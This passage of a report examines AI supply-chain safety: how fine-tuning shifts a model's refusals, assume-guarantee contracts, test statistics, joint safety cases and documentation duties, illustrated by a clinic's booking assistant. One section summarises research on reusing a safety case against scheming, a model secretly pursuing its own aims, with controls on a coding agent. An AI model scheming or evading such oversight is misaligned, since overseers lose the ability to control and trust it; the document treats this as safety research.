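SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the training data, has the best record of these precautions. It lowered harmfulness in all three model families without reducing accuracy, and the researchers were testing it as a comparison method, not as their own proposal. It also adds little training time. In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025), a training step took 0.39 seconds with SafeInstruct, 0.38 without it, and 1.09 with SAP. API customers can use it too. Several of the experiments described earlier also support gentler training, with a lower learning rate or a warm-up, which adds little overhead.

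The more elaborate methods have had mixed results. Lisa, which alternates between training on safety examples and training on the new task, did well on all three models above but was among the seven methods that barely helped in SafeTune's tests. KL penalties reduce emergent misalignment, but they can prevent a model from learning what the developer wants.

A developer can't predict from these results what will happen with a new combination of model and data. Even safety examples protect mainly against the harms they cover, and Dubiński and colleagues' experiments show that a problem reduced by dilution can return when a prompt resembles the training data. The developer has to test the finished model with its real system prompt and in its own domain.

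It also helps to fine-tune a second copy of the model without the precaution, to see how much of any change is due to the precaution itself. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a small Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on harmless data, 95% after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, and 99% after fine-tuning with a defence called SaLoRA. The defence therefore added only 4 of the 17 points gained.

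## What testing would justify trust in the combined system?

An upstream developer's test results apply to the model as the developer tested it, under the same conditions. Engineers express such limits through assume-guarantee reasoning. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues define a contract as a pair of assumptions and guarantees. The assumptions concern a component's environment, and the guarantees about the component's own behaviour apply as long as those assumptions hold. For a foundation model, the assumptions might be that nobody has changed the weights, the upstream filter is on, and customers keep to the stated uses. The guarantee might be that the model gives dangerous answers in fewer than 1% of conversations.

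If an adaptation breaks assumption A, the upstream tests are no longer evidence for guarantee G, though the model may still behave well. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to AI agents that operate software tools. Under its rules, a contract counts as satisfied if its assumption fails, whatever the agent does. An upstream developer could therefore satisfy its contract even if the finished product harms someone.

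Sometimes A holds for only some conversations. In that case,

P(safe) ≥ P(A holds) × P(safe, given that A holds)

Suppose the guarantee is 99% and the upstream developer tested only English, but 40% of a product's users write in Portuguese. The upstream tests support a minimum of only 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%. The true figure is probably far higher, but someone has to test the model in Portuguese to find out.

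Guarantees can also be chained if each one supplies the assumption the next one needs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose this for a robot that a caregiver sends to check on patients. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and rules, another checks that the robot may act in its current surroundings, and a third controls its movements. If each layer works 99% of the time when the one before it has worked, all three work 0.99³, or about 97%, of the time. The paper leaves open what happens to these probabilities when conditions drift after deployment.

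### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a small company builds an assistant that books a clinic's appointments and answers patients' simple questions, such as whether to fast before a blood test. The company starts from a model with public weights, whose upstream developer has published good results on medical safety. The table lists assumptions behind those results, how the company breaks each one, and the test it then needs.

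| Upstream assumption | What the company does | Test it now needs |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are unchanged | Fine-tunes the model on 5,000 of the clinic's old messages | The same safety questions to the original and fine-tuned models |
| The upstream filter is on | Runs the model on its own computers with a different filter | Harmful requests to the model and new filter together, counting what reaches the patient |
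| Users want general information | Lets patients ask about their own medicines | Questions about doses, pregnancy and children, with clinicians grading the answers |
| Conversations are short and in English | Keeps weeks of history and serves Portuguese speakers | Long conversations, and tests in both languages |
| A person reads each answer before acting on it | Lets the assistant book and cancel appointments | Trial runs with a copy of the booking system and invented patients |
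| The model version stays the same | Moves to the upstream developer's next release | All of the above again |

The fifth row shows why the company also has to test the parts together. A patient writes that they have chest pain and would like to see a doctor. The model politely offers the next free appointment and the tool correctly books it for Tuesday, but nobody tells the patient to call an ambulance.

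Products of this kind are already reaching patients. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc announced in June 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared what the company called the first medical software device to use patient-facing language models.

A company might try to restore the assumption about use with a disclaimer telling patients not to rely on the assistant for medical advice. Delegates at a February 2026 workshop held by the MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, thought disclaimers alone were too weak and wanted technical limits on what such products can do. But the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* also notes that patients who find a regulated product too restrictive may turn to a general chatbot that has no such limits.

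### Parts for cars and medical devices

Carmakers have long bought parts from suppliers who don't know which car the part will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), the supplier writes down justified assumptions about the vehicle and derives the part's safety requirements from them. The carmaker later checks these assumptions against the real vehicle. According to the engineering firm Embitel, if they don't match, the engineers analyse the effect and then accept the difference, change the vehicle's design, or change the part.

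Šljivo and colleagues tried a version of this process on a component that moves a lifting arm to a preset position, which they reused in two construction machines. They wrote "strong" contracts for behaviour that must hold in every machine, and "weak" ones for behaviour that depends on the machine. An upstream developer could likewise give a few guarantees for all permitted uses and others for narrower conditions, such as English medical questions with the filter on.

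Medical device makers use the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for third-party software that was not developed to the medical standard, IEC 62304. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (2021) says the device maker must specify what it needs the software to do and what hardware that requires, plan how to integrate and test it, manage the risks, and keep a register of all such software in the product. *On Medical Device Software CE Compliance and Conformity Assessment* (2021) adds that the maker must consider hazards from the software's failures and review published lists of its known faults.

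The FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) similarly says that a maker using off-the-shelf software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety and effectiveness. For machine learning, the consultancy OpenRegulatory (2025) describes a simple practice of freezing the model's weights and treating any change to them as a new release.

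A foundation model today is closer to software of unknown provenance than to a car part, because its developer usually publishes some test results but not a list of assumptions that a customer can check.

### Where the comparison fails

A supplier can specify what a car's microcontroller should do for every permitted input. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) found that engineers can only partly specify the behaviour of machine-learning parts. An earlier report, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), recommended that the standard set different safety requirements depending on whether engineers can specify a function.

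The clinic's assistant has functions of both kinds. The company can specify that the assistant must never book two patients into one slot and must always show the emergency number when somebody mentions chest pain. Ordinary software can enforce the booking rule completely, and the chest-pain rule for any wording the company has listed. No such rules cover the answers to patients' medical questions, so the company can only test a sample of those. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar division for vehicles, drones and robots, in which the foundation model proposes actions and separate components with checkable rules decide what the machine may do. This shrinks the unspecified part of the product but doesn't remove it.

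Lists of known faults also work less well for models. A calendar program might crash on February 29, a fault that a device maker can reproduce and avoid. A model's fault is more often a tendency to answer a loosely defined group of questions badly some of the time.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt note in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that, under European device law, makers are expected to define a device's intended use first and then estimate, reduce and monitor its risks. General-purpose models are hard to fit into that sequence because they can do many things their makers never intended.

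### Assembling a joint safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that its main claim identify the versions of the system and the model, the tasks and tools, the conditions of use, and the acceptable risk. For the clinic, the claim might be that version 3 of the assistant, running on a named model, gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations with the clinic's adult patients. Neither developer can support that claim alone, but they could divide the argument like this:

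| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets G while A holds | Test results and the conditions of the tests | Upstream developer |
| The product keeps to A, apart from listed exceptions | Records of weights, filter, prompts and uses | Downstream developer |
| New tests cover every exception | The tests in the clinic table | Mostly the downstream developer |
| The parts are safe together | Tests of the whole product | Downstream developer or an independent tester |
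| Somebody will notice if this changes | Notices of updates, and monitoring | Both |

The two developers' evidence may overlap more than it seems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the pieces share causes of failure or are valid under different conditions. If both developers use the same automatic grader and it misses dosing errors, the second clean result adds little to the first.

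Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to build on an upstream safety case in practice. They imagined RobotCorp, a maker of robots that work alongside people, which wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case for the risk of scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues aims of its own. Barrett and colleagues found three obstacles to reusing it:

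- Its main claim covered only deployment inside Google, and it assumed that Google's own oversight was in place. A customer gets the model without that oversight.
- It ruled out only "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.
- Its authors and its reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved.

The first obstacle is a broken assumption like those in the clinic table. RobotCorp responded by limiting the agent to its product development team and designing its own controls. Instead of deciding whether to deploy the agent, it also took on a less critical decision, whether to invest in more controls and evidence. Even then, moving from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6 would require new validation before the agent could change the company's code again. The exercise took four people 12 weeks and produced no real evidence that the controls would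 work.

Barrett and colleagues want upstream developers to supply safety cases for their models as components that state the conditions of use, known ways of failing, and the customer's obligations. They report that developers of leading models do not offer these. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), safety cases of any kind are still uncommon in AI, and experts dispute whether they suit general-purpose systems.

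An upstream developer may not want to show its evidence to every customer. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that AI developers could voluntarily and confidentially file information about their foundation models with the agency, HLTH (2026) reports. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that the FDA already does something similar for drugs: the maker of a gel capsule can tell the regulator its ingredients without telling the drug company. Confidential filing could work for evidence but not for assumptions, because a clinic's developer needs to know what conditions the model depends on to avoid breaking them.

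### Testing when the upstream developer discloses little

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) takes the position of a customer who can't inspect the model or its developer. It applies the "zero trust" principle from cybersecurity, which means not assuming that any component is trustworthy, and concentrates testing on the finished application, where people can observe harm.

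His proposal has two stages. In the black-box stage, the tester scans the general model with existing tools such as Garak, Promptfoo and Giskard, and rates the severity of each problem. A dangerous answer is more severe if it appears in an ordinary conversation than if it requires an elaborate attack. In the grey-box stage, the tester still can't see inside the model but knows the customer's users, rules and documents, and uses this knowledge with the severity ratings to estimate risk. The same wrong answer about sedatives would be a larger risk in the clinic's assistant than in a tool for writing advertisements.

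He also wants the application to produce a digitally signed report for every relevant interaction, listing the context, retrieved sources and components involved. Oversight would continue after release because updating the model or the documents can change the application's behaviour.

The proposal is practical because it needs no cooperation from the upstream developer, but Pinacho-Davidson reports no experiments, so nobody knows how many failures it would catch. A digital signature can prove that nobody has altered a report, but not that the report's explanation is correct. The two stages also use different tests, so if the model passes the first and the application fails the second, the customer can't tell whether the adaptation caused the failure or the original model would have failed too.

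### A test plan

To find out what the adaptation changed, the clinic's developer should ask the original and adapted models the same questions, with the same settings and grader. It should ask each question several times. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B answer matched the majority verdict from 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. With three answers, it matched 95% of the time.

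The test questions should cover the intended use and much outside it. Clinicians can write realistic ones about missed doses, worrying symptoms and sick children. Outside the intended use, the developer needs harmful requests from more than one benchmark, since benchmarks often disagree. The developer also needs questions in the same format as the fine-tuning data, and innocent questions on unrelated subjects, which can reveal emergent misalignment.

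The whole product then needs its own tests, with the real system prompt, documents and filter, and these should include some long conversations. The developer should also introduce faults, such as an out-of-date leaflet, a booking system that doesn't respond, or two patients with the same name. Zheng and colleagues want components to report when one of their assumptions fails or their uncertainty is too high, instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact. The developer can test for this by removing the leaflet on blood tests and checking that the assistant refers questions about them to a receptionist.

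Every change calls for repeat tests, including changes to the prompt, the filter and the documents. The FDA is considering whether makers should test a modified device for the same capabilities as before, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*. The agency also recognises that the upstream developer may make the change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the options range from keeping internal records of a change to getting the FDA's permission first. A maker might also agree in advance on which changes it may make and how it will check them.

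The clinic's developer could save money by repeating only the tests for the assumptions that a change affects. But it may not know which assumptions those are, and many interacting failures arise because developers don't foresee such effects. Running a short set of tests on the whole product after every change is a reasonable safeguard, and a new model version justifies running every test again.

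Monitoring has to continue once patients are using the assistant. The MHRA's delegates wanted makers to monitor the model, its prompts and the clinical outcomes together. They doubted that patients would notice when a product had gone beyond its purpose, and suggested that clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors". The clinic could have a nurse read a random sample of conversations each week, and give doctors an easy way to report bad advice that a patient got from the assistant.

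### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the assistant passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of tests. The true rate may be much lower than 1%, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate just below 1%.

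Multiplying the failure rate by the number of conversations gives an estimate of how many failures a product will have. At 100,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1% means 1,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation as a first approximation, assuming that conversations are independent and conditions don't change. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests without a failure it takes to rule out lower rates with the same confidence.

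| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 1 |

These figures are the best case. Test writers often produce many variations of one question, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others. A common correction divides the number of tests by

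1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variations per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 300 tests are 30 questions with 10 variations each, and ρ is 0.1, they are worth only about 158 independent tests, and the upper bound rises to about 1.9%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate. Asking the same question three times makes the verdict on that question more reliable, but it doesn't produce three independent tests either.

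The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is partly deliberate, since the tests imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But even if the system passes every test in such a set, the clinic has no bound on how often ordinary patients will get bad advice. The bound also rises if the grader misses failures. If it misses half of them, 300 tests with no detected failures leave an upper bound of about 2%.

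Comparing the failure rates of two models can take more tests than bounding the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an adaptation has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 3,679 tests of each version, by Kaur's calculation. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 220 tests per version by the same formula. A small company can therefore check that fine-tuning hasn't done serious damage, even if it can't measure small changes.

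Skilled testers can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose, as Kaur does for illustration, that an expert who adapts each message to the last reply can get harmful advice from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the expert gets no harmful advice, the odds that the model is acceptable become nine times higher. Getting equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure. The expert's whole attempt counts as one test, however many messages it contains. The developer also has to check the 90% figure by having the expert test a model known to be unsafe, such as a copy of the assistant with its refusals deliberately removed. If the expert finds nothing wrong with that copy, a clean result on the real assistant is very little evidence that it is safe.

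No small company will run 300,000 tests before release, but a product with 100,000 conversations a day reaches that number in three days. Monitoring can therefore detect failures that are too rare for testing to find, but those failures reach real patients. The company can limit the harm by first having receptionists check the assistant's draft replies, then opening the assistant to one clinic, and finally to all of them.

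### What it costs and who should pay

Testing takes a long time mainly because people have to read the answers. Suppose the clinic's developer runs 3,000 conversations on both the original and adapted models, three times each, for a total of 18,000. If a clinician spends two minutes on each, that takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. An automatic grader could do most of this. A clinician would still read 5% of the conversations to check the grader, which would take 30 hours. These figures are invented, but the proportions are probably realistic.

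Ruling out a given failure rate takes as many tests for a company that serves one clinic as for one that serves a thousand, but the smaller company has far less revenue to pay for them. Its total potential harm is also smaller, since a 1% failure rate at 100 conversations a day means one failure a day. That is a reason for a regulator to require less testing from it, though the risk to each patient is the same.

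It makes sense for the upstream developer to pay for tests that every customer would otherwise repeat. If a set of medical safety tests costs $1 million and 10,000 customers rely on the results, each customer's share is $100. The downstream developer should pay for tests of its own prompts, documents and tools, because nobody else can use the results and because it decides how complicated the product is. An objection is that the upstream developer will pass its costs on to all customers, including those whose products carry little risk. Charging extra to customers who want the medical evidence would mostly solve this problem.

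Updates are a harder case. If an upstream developer replaces a model and each of 1,000 customers spends $5,000 on new tests, they pay $5 million in total, none of which the developer covers. Making the developer pay for these tests would discourage needless updates, but also useful ones that repair safety faults. A cheaper remedy is to keep the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one, unless the old one is dangerous.

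Small companies that supply clinics could also split the cost of one set of realistic patient conversations. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold such sets and control access to them, so that developers can't train their models on the questions. The MHRA's delegates suggested that the regulator could provide guidelines and tools for companies to run their own safety checks. A company that still can't afford to test medical advice can sell an assistant that only books appointments and answers every medical question with the clinic's phone number and the emergency number.

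## What must the two developers tell each other?

The clinic's developer can check the upstream developer's assumptions only if it knows them, and the upstream developer can warn only about uses it has heard of. Neither currently gets much of this information.

### What downstream developers have to go on

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people and surveyed 86 who build software on models that others have trained. Survey respondents rated 11 difficulties from 1 to 5. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied for first with a shortage of staff, at 4.26, but ten of the 11 scored 4 or more, so the exact ranking means little. One interviewee complained that the available benchmarks often don't match the tasks and domains of a real project.

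Downstream developers don't write much down either. The survey scored eight practices on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task), and the two lowest averages were for keeping clear documentation (2.93) and collecting users' feedback about safety (2.86). Those are the two practices that would give an upstream developer something to learn from. One interviewee saw disclaimers in the documentation as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

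Better documents would also have to be read to be useful. Only five of the 18 interviewees talked about studying information on a model's safety, while eight talked about relying on companies to follow good practice.

Gao and colleagues also sorted the 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. Half involved an unreliable model, 31% involved careless or unintended use, and 15% involved both. Preventing a case that involves both may take knowledge from both developers, since the foundation model's developer knows its limits and the downstream developer knows how it will be used. The classification doesn't show how often better documents would have helped.

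The sample is a weak point. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a large public library of models, to get 13 interviews, and recruited the other five interviewees from their own contacts. The survey respondents came from an online panel, and 40% had two years' experience or less in software engineering. More experienced teams may document better.

### How far a firm can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see its own supply chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with, but often nothing further. Even within that range, its knowledge is incomplete. The model's supplier may not know what its customers' products are for, and the customers may not know how the supplier trained and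 tested the model.

Assessing a product's risk takes both kinds of knowledge, and in many cases nobody has both. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that laws based on risk management, such as the EU's AI Act, arguably don't suit AI supply chains. This seems too strong for two developers with a contract, since they can ask each other for the information they lack. It is more convincing for a longer chain, like the one that may have connected OpenAI to the Alilo bunny through a reseller.

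Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason firms don't pass on what they know about risks. They add that a firm may not realise it has created a risk. A duty to disclose doesn't help in that case, which is one reason the two developers should exchange raw test results as well as conclusions.

Outsiders see even less than the two developers do. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search of more than 13,000 public documents to map the links between about 9,700 organisations. The map is most complete around the large model developers where the search began. It leaves out private deals, which a regulator would often need to know about to trace a fault from a small product back to its model.

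The war in Iran offers a contested example. Maven, a targeting system that Palantir supplies to the US military, was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude when a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26 (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, November 2026).

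Both companies' statements may be true, but neither establishes what went wrong. Amodei's answer is what we would expect from the accountability horizon, because Claude was inside another company's product and a third party was using it. Military secrecy would explain his answer equally well, and no documentation form would overcome that secrecy. Claude may also have had no part in the strike.

The combination of products has since changed. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", with no operational impact. Anyone reconstructing what Claude contributed would now need the old model version and records from the time of the strike.

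### What gets lost between firms

Information can become less accurate even when firms do share it. Hopkins and colleagues examined this using a hiring tool in which one company's model reads scanned documents, another extracts the relevant text, a third predicts the candidate's quality, and the last recommends whether to hire. Suppose the law requires the toolmaker to explain each recommendation. A common kind of explanation estimates how much the result would change if each input changed slightly. Fitting one can take hundreds or thousands of queries to a model, so doing this for every supplier's model would be very expensive. The toolmaker therefore analyses only its own model and combines the result with its suppliers' explanations.

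The toolmaker multiplies the two firms' estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra year of experience raises the supplier's score by 2 points, and each point raises the final rating by 3, so the extra year raises the rating by 6. If both firms overestimate their own part by 10%, the toolmaker gets 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high. If four firms in a row each overestimated by 10%, the result would be 46% too high.

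Random errors partly cancel out, so Hopkins and colleagues calculated the average squared error. For a chain of d models, they proved that

error at the end ≤ Cᵈ⁻¹ × E + K × (1 + C + … + Cᵈ⁻²)

where E is the error in the first model's explanation, and C and K are constants that depend partly on how noisy each firm's estimates are. If C is greater than 1, this upper limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

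In simulations, the combined explanations became less accurate as chains got longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. Rejected applicants would also have had to change more to get a different result if they followed the combined explanation rather than an explanation of the whole system.

The simulations used small networks and artificial data, and in these chains each model takes another's output as its input, which isn't how fine-tuning works. A chain of two developers is also the shortest possible. Hopkins and colleagues still urge care with any information passed along a supply chain. That is a reason for the clinic to ask for the upstream developer's test questions and graded answers instead of a reseller's summary.

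They also warn about suppliers with hidden connections. In the doctors' app, the foundation model's training text might overlap with the records a hospital supplied. The finished model could then be overconfident about material that appears in both, and the app's developer wouldn't know to check for it.

### What each developer needs to know

The downstream developer needs four things from the upstream developer:

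- **Tested uses.** These should include the languages, the length of conversations and the filters that were running. A good result in English doesn't help a developer whose model becomes less safe only in Portuguese.
- **Known weaknesses.** The most useful addition would be the effects of common adaptations. An upstream developer could fine-tune its own model on a few popular datasets and publish how refusals changed, which would save every customer from discovering the same fragility.
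- **Assumptions.** These are the conditions under which the upstream guarantees hold.
- **Change notices.** These should arrive early enough for customers to repeat their tests.

The upstream developer needs four things in return:

- **Intended use.** This includes the audience, for example whether the product is meant for children.
- **Type of adaptation.** The downstream developer should say whether it fine-tuned the model or wrapped it, by what method, and which safeguards it replaced. It can describe the subject, format and size of its training data without handing over patients' records.
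- **Test results.** Results from before and after the adaptation would be most useful. A single clinic can't tell whether its model's decline is unusual, but a supplier with results from 50 medical customers could.
- **Incidents.** Reports should identify the model version and include the relevant prompts and documents, with personal details removed.

The developers should send each other some of this information without being asked. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, distinguishes between "push", where the holder sends information unprompted, and "pull", where the other party asks for it. Change notices have to be pushed, because customers can't ask about an update they don't know about. Pull suits questions that depend on the product, such as why the clinic's assistant gave a particular wrong answer.

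Schnurr also wants suppliers to tell customers about serious incidents in other products that use the same model. If one clinic's assistant misses a symptom after an update, other clinics could check theirs the same day.

An investigation may need records from both sides. Schnurr notes that customers who use a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs. The clinic would know what the patient wrote and which leaflet the system retrieved, while the supplier might know which version of the model answered and whether a filter was triggered.

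### What existing documents cover

The most common document is the model card, a description that a developer publishes with its model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card. A keyword search flagged 376 of the cards as having safety content, but the keywords included ordinary words such as "capabilities", "environment" and "availability", so the true number is probably lower.

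A model's popularity had almost no relation to how much its card covered. Coverage depended more on the developer. Meta's and Google's cards used safety terms often, while Qwen cards used them less. Many cards gave only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without stating what the developer had tested or when the safeguards failed.

Chae and colleagues propose a Safety Card for models with public weights. The developer would report which other models generated training data or judged answers, since a model can pick up another's habits that way. The developer would also report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, rephrased ones, role-play and gradual escalation over a long conversation. The card also includes a notice for anyone who fine-tunes the model that the safety results apply only to the original release, and that the adapted model needs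 new tests and an updated card. This notice is probably the most valuable part, because harmless fine-tuning can change refusals so much.

In the EU, Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that want to build on those models, and an annex lists the minimum contents. Developers can meet this duty by following a code of practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The table compares the annex and the form with the eight items above.

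| Information | AI Act duty | Code's form | Safety Card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream: tested uses | Intended tasks and suitable kinds of product, but not safety test results | Intended uses and restrictions | Intended and discouraged uses, with test methods and results |
| Downstream: known weaknesses | Enough to understand the model's limitations | Capabilities and limitations, in general terms | Specific failures, and areas not tested |
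| Downstream: assumptions | Mostly technical requirements | Mostly technical requirements | A checklist, for example whether the developer expects users to fine-tune the model |
| Downstream: change notices | Documents kept up to date | Documents kept up to date | Version and date of last update; no notice to users |
| Upstream: intended use | No | No | On the adapted model's own card |
| Upstream: type of adaptation | No | No | On the adapted model's own card |
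| Upstream: test results | No | No | On the adapted model's own card |
| Upstream: incidents | No | No | A contact for safety concerns |

The clinic's developer would learn from the Act and the form roughly what a model is for and how to connect it to other software, but neither covers what happens to refusals after fine-tuning. The Safety Card does better, but it isn't designed for models behind an API. None of the three regularly gives the upstream developer information about adapted products, though an updated Safety Card comes closest if the upstream developer happens to find it.

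Chae and colleagues explain that the duty also generally doesn't apply to models under free and open-source licences, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. About 61% of the 500 models have permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0. A developer that restricts harmful uses in its licence may therefore have to give its customers more documentation than one that allows any use.

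For products in the Act's high-risk category, such as recruitment tools, Article 25(4) also requires suppliers and the company responsible for the product to agree in writing on what information, access and help the suppliers will provide. Schnurr suggests starting with the Model Documentation Form and adding items such as the scope of the supplier's tests and what might make the model perform worse.

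### Secrets, security, cost and unread paperwork

Upstream developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Training methods and data sources can be trade secrets, and detailed performance figures may help competitors. A list of weaknesses can also help attackers. A completed Safety Card, for instance, includes the least effort needed to remove a model's safeguards and the most effective way to do it. The clinic needs to know that a little fine-tuning can weaken refusals, but it doesn't need to know the exact method.

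Schnurr's answer is to disclose information in layers, according to how sensitive it is:

| Layer | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | The model's purpose, main functions and version |
| Confidential | The customer, under a non-disclosure agreement | Performance figures, test procedures |
| Restricted | A regulator or trusted third party | Sources of data, internal procedures, security flaws |

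This resolves most of the conflict for a model behind an API, where every customer has a contract. It works less well for public weights, because anyone can download them and the developer may not know who has. A developer could offer confidential details to companies that register, but everyone else would get only the public layer. The restricted layer also has a legal gap, because Article 25(4) requires suppliers to inform the company that makes the product. Schnurr therefore thinks sending the information to a regulator instead would need official guidance.

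The burden of answering requests is a serious objection for suppliers with thousands of customers. Schnurr warns that too many speculative questions could delay answers to the important ones, and that suppliers might stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine if their duties are unclear or excessive. He would let a supplier decline any request that isn't necessary for a specific legal obligation. Customers could ask for more when a component has more influence on the product's risk. A foundation model usually has a great deal of influence, so this limit should protect makers of minor components more than upstream developers.

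More documentation does not guarantee more safety. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory disclosures to consumers, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone, but they argue that readers of model cards are more expert. The interviews by Gao and colleagues give some reason to doubt this argument, since more developers talked about trusting companies than about studying a model's safety information. But developers may ignore today's model cards because the cards contain so little.

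Researchers could test whether a Safety Card works better than an ordinary model card by giving each to a different group of developers, for the same model, and counting how many in each group notice that the model is unsuitable for a particular product. Chae and colleagues call for controlled experiments on how downstream developers behave. Until there are results, a short card that puts assumptions and known failures first seems a better choice than a long one.

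### Passing information along existing contracts

A product may depend on companies that its developer has no contract with. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT models, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on Copilot might deal only with Microsoft. Schnurr considers having the company make a separate agreement with each supplier, including OpenAI, but prefers that it ask Microsoft, which would then ask OpenAI. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) also supports going through direct contracts, because a company may not even be able to identify every supplier further up the chain.

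Passing information along the chain of existing contracts is more practical than direct contact between developers, especially for AI agents that call on several models and web services. A search engine's provider may not know that the engine has become part of a recruitment tool, because the connection exists only while the agent is running. But every intermediary can delay, shorten or misunderstand the information. Contracts could reduce this problem by requiring intermediaries to pass on documents unchanged.

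Schnurr would also limit the Article 25(4) duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk product. A supplier could generally avoid the duty by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms, unless it had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the use. This would protect companies from duties they could not have foreseen, but it would also give suppliers a reason not to ask what their customers are building, which is the information suppliers most need. Several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the project, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views.

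Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing from banking's "know your customer" rules, which require firms to find out who they are dealing with. Similar rules could require an upstream developer to ask each API customer about the product, its audience and any planned fine-tuning. The answers could be false or out of date, and they would not cover anyone who downloads public weights. Still, a developer that has asked can't easily claim it didn't know how its customers planned to use the model.

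Small companies also have little power to negotiate. Cobbe and colleagues observe that large AI suppliers typically offer contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. The Act allows the EU's AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms. The clinic's developer could cite these in negotiations, but a supplier wouldn't have to accept them.

Schnurr concedes that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when it matters most. By then each company may fear that its records will be used against it. The contract should therefore specify which logs each side keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over.

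## Who is legally responsible when the parts interact?

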